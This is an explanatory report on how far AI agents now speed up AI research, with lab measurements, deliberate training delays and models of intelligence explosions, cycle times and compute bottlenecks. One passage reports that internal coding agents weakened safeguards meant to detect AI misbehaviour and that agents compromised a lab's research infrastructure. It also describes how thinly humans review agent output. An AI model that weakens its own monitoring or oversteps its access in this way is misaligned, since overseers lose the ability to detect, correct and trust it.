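*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI had to estimate both how long a person would have needed and whether the agent had succeeded. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose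 outcome was uncertain. The November comparison used an updated method.

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents completed without help 79% of the tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can save a lot of time or none, depending on how long its results take to check. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks. The agent completes 4.6 of them on average, which saves 13.8 hours. If checking takes half an hour per task, the researcher still saves 8.8 hours. If it takes an hour and a half, the researcher loses 1.2 hours.

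Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, presents this as one of three measures for the public to follow, alongside the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's role on a six-level scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time.

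"Led" is the second-highest level, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. No task reached the highest level, but more than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI. Claude supplied the ratings for an index of its own importance, so a shared bias could affect every category. But that bias would need to have changed a great deal since February to explain the whole increase.

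Neither percentage measures how much faster the next model arrives. In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Even if employees did produce four times as much, models would not improve four times as fast, because experiments would still take their usual time on a limited number of chips. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that progress would double if everyone simply worked about five times as fast.

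METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

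People still supply most of the direction. OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and its researchers credited them to humans. The researchers said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, but they complained about the agents' judgement. Anthropic gives an example of what agents can do once someone has chosen the problem. Two human researchers spent about a week on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could reach. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

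People review very little of what AI agents do at this scale. Anthropic's live monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behaviour by AI. An agent that helps to build its successor could weaken the checks on that successor in the same way.

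### Speeding up the next training run

A model can contribute most directly to its successor by reducing the computation needed to train it. Chen and colleagues name AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, as one of the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the resulting versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes.

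AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and shortened training by 1% overall. Since Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, the system helped train its own future versions. The overall saving was much smaller than the speedup because, on these figures, the routine took up only about 5% of the training time, which is also the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

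AlphaEvolve also improved how jobs are scheduled across Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. This gain is also small, but it lasts, and Google can use the recovered capacity for anything, including experiments for the next model. DeepMind added that the search took days and that engineers would have needed far longer.

A much larger figure comes from a test that Anthropic runs on every new model. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

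This does not mean that Mythos Preview could train its own successor 52 times as fast, because the test's starting code leaves much room for improvement, while engineers have already spent years on the code for the largest runs. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better guide to how much a single discovery helps in those runs, although a current model might make many more such discoveries. Agents also save time by keeping a run going. When a routine software upgrade started to crash tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

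### Waiting on purpose

Some of the time between models comes from delays that developers choose. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its safeguards. On 7 August, it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

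The August restriction mostly shifted computation to other models. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%.

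In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

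The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have much less effect on the technology as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's modelled estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because research continues during the six weeks, so the training run starts later but with better methods.

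A six-week delay in getting a new model can set research back by only a few days. If the new model would make research 6% faster, for example, going without it for 42 days loses roughly 2.5 days of progress. The loss would be larger if the new model sped up research much more, or if the company also stopped its experiments. Amodei's judgement and Lifland's estimate are compatible, because a company can lose six weeks of its lead over a competitor while the field as a whole loses almost no progress.

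Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposes a delay at the point where a new model starts to help build the next. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. Lifland's group modelled both periods on the assumption that the wait applies to each new model, and the effects are much larger than that of the single training delay:

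| Chosen delay | Median effect in the model |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, repeated | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait, repeated | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The second milestone is delayed more than the first, presumably because more new models, each with its own wait, come before it. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. He describes the assumptions for the longer wait as generous, since the modelled rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in small steps. Lifland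 recommends a longer wait and would prefer to limit the compute that companies spend on AI research. That limit would also prevent them from moving the compute to another model, as OpenAI did in August.

Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so its customers will use the existing models for longer. The pause alone does not prevent the company from using a new model internally, where it could begin to help with its successor after 14 days.

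## How does the time needed to build each successor limit the speed of improvement?

Anthropic's 14-day wait sets a minimum on the company's cycle time, because a new model cannot help with its successor any sooner. The minimum matters more the shorter the cycles would otherwise become. Suppose a hypothetical system needs 100 days to build its first successor, and each successor works twice as fast as the one before. The cycles last 100 days, then 50, then 25 and so on, and their total stays under 200 days however many there are. If no cycle can be shorter than 14 days, the first three still take 175 days, but every later one adds another 14. Ten generations then take 273 days instead of just under 200, and a hundred take 1,533 days, more than four years.

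Solomonoff described a version without a minimum in 1985. Computers double in speed in two years, and AI systems running on them then take over the work of making them faster. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year, so after four years the speed is infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what such an outcome requires. If the nth cycle takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to the system's capability, capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

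T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Ord calls this singular growth. He does not expect any real system to become infinitely capable, and he treats the date as a sign of where the model must stop applying.

Large gains cannot make up for cycles that shrink too slowly. If the nth cycle takes 100/n days, the cycles last 100 days, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on, and eventually become arbitrarily short. But ten of them take 293 days, a thousand take 749 and a million take 1,439, and the total has no upper limit. Growth is then never singular, even if every cycle multiplies capability by a million. If the nth cycle takes 100/n^1.01 days instead, infinitely many cycles fit into about 27 and a half years, and a gain of only 1/n in the nth cycle is enough for singular growth. Whether growth is singular therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the cycles shorten,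 and even singular growth may be very slow for decades.

Doubling time differs from cycle time because it also depends on how much each cycle achieves. If successive 90-day cycles multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from 90 days to 45 and then to 22.5, although the cycles stay the same length. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it is heading for a singularity.

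### A delay that never shrinks

Many models of an intelligence explosion assume that the rate of progress at any moment depends on the system's capability at that moment. This assumption works well for audio feedback, where a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip around the loop takes about a tenth of a second, and listeners hear the volume rise smoothly. In AI development, a round of improvement can take months, and a model that leaves out this delay gives a different result.

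A simple equation shows how. Let capability x start at 1 and grow at a rate equal to its own square:

x′(t) = x(t)²

The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. Now let the rate depend on the capability the system had half a unit of time earlier, with x equal to 1 at all times before t = 0:

x′(t) = x(t − 0.5)²

Until t = 0.5, the system draws only on its original capability of 1, so it grows at a steady rate and reaches 1.5. Over the next half unit, it draws on values between 1 and 1.5 and reaches about 2.29 at t = 1, when the system without a delay is infinite. In every later half unit, the capability that drives growth is also already fixed and finite, so the increase is finite too. Growth is still very fast, with x at about 8.7 by t = 2 and about 163 by t = 3.

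Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved a similar result for a standard economic model of research. Software of quality A supplies the research labour, but it starts to do so only after a delay D:

A′(t) = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t − D))^λ

Here β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find, λ measures how strongly progress responds to more research labour, and c and k are constants. Without a delay, A becomes infinite at a finite date if λ is larger than β, but any fixed delay, however short, prevents this. With illustrative values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, A becomes infinite after 16.65 months without a delay.

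The growth that replaces the explosion is still fast. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had become 10 times better would be 100 times better after 6.4 months, 10,000 times better after about 13 months, and 100 million times better after about 19 months.

In the version of the model without a delay, a service floor that keeps a constant share of the AI workforce on other tasks postpones the explosion but does not prevent it. A floor of 0.4 would roughly double the wait, from 16.65 months to 34, and a floor of 0.9 would extend it much further. By contrast, a delay of a single day would prevent the explosion.

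### A ceiling on how fast gains can build on each other

A delay also limits how quickly one improvement can lead to the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a whole development system, including its models, researchers, data centres and tests. Its capability x grows at the rate

x′(t) = r(t) · f(x(t)) · e^(Φ(x(t − τ), t))

The factor r is the baseline productivity of research. The factor f is how productive direct work remains as capability rises, and it falls as the easier improvements run out. Φ is the boost AI gives to research. It depends on capability at an earlier time, t − τ, because an improvement takes time τ to go through training, testing and deployment before it makes research more productive. Burtsev measures x on a logarithmic scale, so x rises by the same amount each time the cost of a fixed set of tasks halves.

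Three quantities determine whether improvements amplify each other. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a small rise in capability would increase later research productivity if nothing were lost along the way. The share of this gain that survives the development process is χ, between 0 and 1, and it is low if, for example, people cannot review most of what the AI produces. The rate at which further progress gets harder is σ. The reproduction number is

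R = χa / σ

With a = 4, χ = 0.5 and σ = 1, R is 2. If slow review let only an eighth of the gain through, R would drop to 0.5, even though the AI would be just as capable.

To see what R does, suppose that a discovery puts the system slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. If progress is currently moving at speed v, the lead changes at the rate

ξ′(t) = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ)

Being ahead immediately makes further progress harder, which gives the negative term. It also makes research more productive, but only after the delay, which gives the positive term. If the lead grows as e^(λt), substituting this into the equation and cancelling gives the characteristic equation:

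λ + vσ = vχa · e^(−λτ)

Dividing both sides by vσ turns it into

1 + λ/(vσ) = R · e^(−λτ)

If R is below 1, no positive λ can satisfy this, because the left side would be above 1 and the right side below it. Burtsev shows that every small lead then fades. If R is above 1, a positive solution exists. The left side is then greater than 1, so R · e^(−λτ) must be too, and therefore

λ < ln R / τ

More research effort raises v and brings λ closer to this ceiling, but never past it. If R = 2 and τ is half a year, a lead doubles at best every half year, however much effort the developers add. The characteristic equation gives these doubling times for R = 2:

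| Pace of research per year (vσ) | Delay of half a year | Delay of a quarter of a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 years | 1.01 years |
| 10 | 0.59 years | 0.34 years |
| 100 | 0.51 years | 0.26 years |
| Without limit | 0.50 years | 0.25 years |

The first tenfold increase in pace more than halves the doubling time, but with a half-year delay the next tenfold increase reduces it by only about a month. At that point, shortening the delay helps far more than speeding up research. Without any delay, a pace of 100 would double the lead every two and a half days.

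Because x is a logarithm, a doubled lead is larger than it sounds. A system that does its tasks at 10% less than the expected cost would do them at 19% less after one doubling and 34% less after another. Li and colleagues' equation is a special case of Burtsev's. If x is the logarithm of A, then σ is β, χa is λ, and the ceiling is the long-run growth rate of log A. The two models have different purposes but give the same result for how a fixed delay limits growth because they share an equation, so the match is not independent evidence that real development behaves this way.

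A system can also pass R = 1 without anybody noticing. If R is 1.05, the pace is 1 and the delay is six months, a lead takes about 21 years to double. A company with R below 1 can still progress quickly by adding staff and computers. The speed of progress alone is therefore not enough to tell whether R is above or below 1.

### Scenarios, not estimates

Burtsev illustrates the model with a scale on which x is 0 in 2026 and 1 at the limit of present methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, arrives at 0.5. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much stronger performance on the same tasks, arrives at 0.8. Burtsev sets the pace without AI feedback so that AGI takes 24 years, in line with expert surveys whose median dates were around 2050. The delay is always half a year, and only the recursive gain changes:

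| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R reached | Years until AGI | Further years until ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are scenarios, not forecasts, and their dates follow from values chosen to show different kinds of behaviour. Burtsev considers half a year a plausible delay, but says no direct measurements constrain the recursive gain, the rate at which progress gets harder, or the rate at which χ rises with capability.

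In the fastest scenario, the step from AGI to ASI takes 0.45 years, which is less than the delay. This is consistent with the ceiling, which limits how quickly a small lead can compound but not how much capability a single cycle can add. During those months, a burst of improvements from the previous half year is reaching the system's research for the first time. People who hoped to use the delay to react could find that most of the change came within one cycle.

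A short delay also does not make up for weak feedback. Burtsev compares closed laboratories that share little with an open network whose members reuse each other's advances. The network goes from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, while the laboratories take 6.1, even though the network has a longer delay (0.5 years, compared with 0.3). Every member of the network starts with an R below 1, but their combined R can be above 1. For example, if two companies each have an R of 0.6 and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, their combined R is 1.1.

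Cunningham and colleagues derived a closely related threshold and made a very rough attempt to calibrate it. In their model, Anthropic would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%. Employees' reports of much higher output do not show that the company has met this condition, because labour is only one input to research. Even if a company passed the threshold, its cycle time would limit how fast the gains could compound.

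### Does retraining prevent an explosion?

Burtsev's ceiling moves if a more capable system can shorten the delay. Training is an obvious place to save time, since developers normally have to train each new generation from scratch. Tom Davidson analysed this step in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note published by the research group Forethought. The analysis starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and assumes that further progress comes from better software, not more hardware.

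Davidson estimates that if every improvement took effect immediately, software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, a developer has to improve the software and then train a model with it, so doubling the overall pace means halving the time for both steps. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research time, and one more lets the developer halve the training time.

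That sixth doubling shortens training instead of making the AI more capable. Developers normally use more efficient training to get a better model from the same amount of computation, but here the developer trains an equally good model with half the computation, in half the time. If research took 12 months and training took three, six doublings would reduce them to six months and one and a half months. The acceleration still happens, but it takes about 20% longer than it would without retraining. Retraining has much more effect on the fastest scenarios. In an extreme case where a single software doubling would otherwise have doubled the pace, retraining raises the number needed to two.

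The calculation treats research and training as sequential steps, although in practice researchers keep working while a model trains. It also assumes that developers can spread training over enough chips to finish it in half the time. If they can't, Davidson says, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

Davidson's spreadsheet models give a less reassuring picture for anyone hoping for a fast explosion. They begin with software that already doubles in efficiency roughly every month, about ten times today's pace. In the model without retraining, all the compute goes into finding better algorithms, which take effect at once. In the other, half of it goes into continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months pass before modelled capability becomes infinite:

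| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the spreadsheet, an initial training run of 100 days makes the explosion take about three times as long as it would without retraining. In the theoretical analysis, it takes only 20% longer. The results differ mainly because the spreadsheet assumes that AI takes over research suddenly, when software progress is ten times faster than now but a training run still lasts 100 days. In the theoretical analysis, training gets shorter as everything else speeds up, so a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time the pace had risen tenfold, and would no longer cause much delay. With an initial run of 30 days, the explosion in the spreadsheet takes about twice as long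 as it would without retraining. Some of the slowdown in the spreadsheet comes from the model with retraining having only half as much compute for research, rather than from waiting for training to finish.

Which result applies therefore depends on whether automation comes suddenly or gradually. Davidson concludes that an explosion within ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when AI takes over research, but much more plausible if developers have already cut them to a month or less.

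The other way around the delay is to make improvements that need no new training run. Better instructions, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model take effect almost immediately. Davidson leaves these improvements out of the retraining model, but thinks they might allow a very fast explosion. Li and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, since it does not apply to a system with immediate as well as delayed feedback.

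Ord is more doubtful. The loops that could improve AI range from seconds for a change to a harness, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own harness may make some progress, but Ord thinks its gains would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same. Experiments with self-modifying agents fit this view so far, though few have run for long.

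Ord also expects every loop to have some minimum duration. Progress would then speed up while cycles were getting shorter, settle into steady exponential growth once they could shrink no further, and finally level off. The steady phase could still be extremely fast. With 30-day cycles, a gain of 10% per cycle multiplies capability by about 3.2 in a year, and a gain of 50% multiplies it by about 139. Even if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

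### Why more researchers cannot shorten every cycle

A company with millions of AI researchers can shorten a cycle by assigning more of them to it only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that standard growth models wrongly assume that adding researchers can shorten any cycle. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery produce only one discovery.

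Some of the work of building a successor has to be done in sequence. An experiment has "serial depth" if its later calculations have to wait for its earlier ones. In a training run, for example, each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced. More computers can run more experiments side by side, but shortening any one of them takes better technology, such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that some problems require a chain of dependent steps that no amount of parallel hardware can efficiently replace.

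Suppose a 100-day cycle contains 40 days of steps that must be done in sequence and 60 days of work that can be divided perfectly among researchers. Doubling the number of researchers cuts the cycle to 70 days. Ten times as many researchers cut it to 46 days, and a million times as many cut it to just over 40. Getting below 40 days requires shortening the sequential steps, for example by building a simulator accurate enough to replace a slow test.

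Coordination imposes a separate limit. Researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and choose promising directions. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps with this, including the systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. At any given time, this technology limits how many researchers can work together productively. If present tools can coordinate at most 10,000 agents on a project, a company with a million agents gains nothing on that project by adding another million.

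AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and share code and records. This might raise the limit a great deal in one jump, but the limit would still be finite. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied group.

Whether and when an explosion happens depends on how quickly the coordination tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the effective number of researchers grows, an explosion can proceed as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than that, yet still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

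Trammell does not claim to know which of these is right, and notes that AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of systems. Individual systems may become better at choosing experiments, and developers could make their agents more varied. Burtsev, who cites Trammell's report, accepts that limits on parallel work may slow research before the delay does.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period distinguishes the losses caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of a long research effort. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools increase the number of agents a project can use.

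Some recent experiments resemble parts of this test. *Agensh* (2026) measured how well groups of agents could recreate existing software in six hours. For the document converter pandoc, the program written by one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, compared with 50.9% for 128 agents and 55.1% for 1,024. On average, each doubling of the group added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and about 1.4 after that. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a similar pattern from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which teams of up to 100 agents worked on 24-hour tasks and each extra agent helped less.

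Large groups of agents can still be useful despite diminishing returns. About ten thousand agents working at the same time produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. But OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much time the other agents saved.

Better coordination seems to raise the limit. In all seven comparisons in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote code for graphics processors that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from agents that worked independently. Agents that shared experience without specialised roles also did worse than agents with both, so communication alone was not enough.

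*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped on three of four tasks, raising the average score in a programming contest by 21%. It did not help on the task closest to AI research, improving the training of a small language model. All the agents slowed down as their records grew, because they made smaller and smaller changes to what they had already tried. Restarting a team of four from its best result and erasing everything else led to better results on every task, including the training task.

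In that task, each training run lasted five minutes. A chain of 100 such runs, each depending on the result of the last, would take a little over eight hours. If each run took a week, the same chain would take almost two years, and adding agents would not shorten it.

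## How far can improvement go on fixed resources?

A company that buys no more chips can still write better software for the ones it has. If AI does the research, each improvement lets the same chips do more research, so progress might keep accelerating without new hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. How far it could go depends on whether more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of experiments, and on how much better the software can get.

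### A ceiling on the pace

AI research takes thinking, to produce ideas and design tests, and compute, to run the tests. Economists often combine two such inputs in a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K the compute for experiments and L the amount of thinking, all as multiples of their present values. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. The lower ρ is, the more the scarcer input holds back the pace. Instead of ρ, economists often give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). They call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

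Tom Davidson uses this formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to set out an objection that he then disputes. With K fixed at 1, equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes

Y = [0.5 + 0.5·L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and the bracket falls towards 0.5, so the pace rises towards 0.5^(−5), which is 32. A hundred thousand times as much thinking makes progress 20 times as fast, and no amount makes it more than 32 times as fast. The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

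| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | No limit |

Economists estimate that ρ is between about −1.2 and −0.15 in other industries. Epoch AI used an estimate of −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon end.

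The ceiling limits how fast software improves, not how good it can eventually become. At 32 times today's pace, a decade of progress would take less than four months, and nothing in the formula stops progress from continuing. Progress slows only if further improvements get harder to find, which in Burtsev's model can also end amplification. Suppose that at the ceiling the first doubling of efficiency takes a month, and each later doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. Ten doublings then take 1,023 months, or 85 years. Efficiency has no maximum in this example, but after a few years progress would be so slow that there would seem to be one. A true maximum requires a limit on what any program can do, such as the lower bound of 9/4 on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which OpenAI proved in November 2026.

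### What AI companies buy

Estimates from factories may not carry over to AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked instead at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. If a company does its research as cheaply as it can, its ratio of research compute K to staff H follows their relative price:

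ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the company uses 2^σ times as much compute per employee. That is six times as much if σ is 2.58, but only 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one per company per year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job adverts, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that thinking and compute are strong substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that the two are almost perfect complements.

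The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. If the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest models grow a hundredfold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size costs ten times as much. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Given the falling price of compute, this suggests that they were using it to replace people, whereas the rising price of experiments suggests that they were paying more for something they could not do without.

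The data cannot show which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on experiments "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. All the data also come from a period when people did nearly all the thinking.

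Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software improvements alone can produce an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

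### Why the ceiling may be far off

Davidson thinks that estimates from other industries make the ceiling look too low. Economists measured ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. They also measured the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Estimates over longer periods tend to show more substitution, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a newly abundant input. Davidson expects fast AI researchers to reorganise in days or weeks.

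Another of his replies would remove the ceiling. Research needs compute to run experiments, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability and do twice as much thinking. This doubles both K and L in the formula, which doubles Y whatever the value of ρ.

This works only if experiments can stay small while the largest models improve. If researchers learn only from experiments close to the scale of the largest models, the number they can run stays fixed. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress did not slow over the previous decade, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because training runs grew faster than the stock of chips. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero.

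Davidson also finds it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the code, and they would need only one route to better AI that was not limited by compute. These are informed judgements rather than measurements. He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion, which he defines as a gain without new hardware, in under a year, equivalent to having at least 100,000 times as much training compute.

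### When does improvement sustain itself?

Even without a ceiling, progress speeds up only if each gain in efficiency produces enough extra research to pay for the next. Cunningham and colleagues write this as a product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

(efficiency from research) × (research from capability) × (capability from efficiency) > 1

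They set the first at 1 because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency raises that score by about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, which gives their threshold of 15% more research effort per point.

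Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is 9% per point. They took the fourfold gain in output reported by Anthropic's staff and spread it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, and the product of the three elasticities is 0.56. The reported gain is probably too high, and a smaller gain would lower the product further. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the researchers expect the effect to be growing.

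Crossing the threshold might also bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute use by a factor of a million, training as a whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT. In a single run, the agent found cheap improvements at first, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than gains from human labour.

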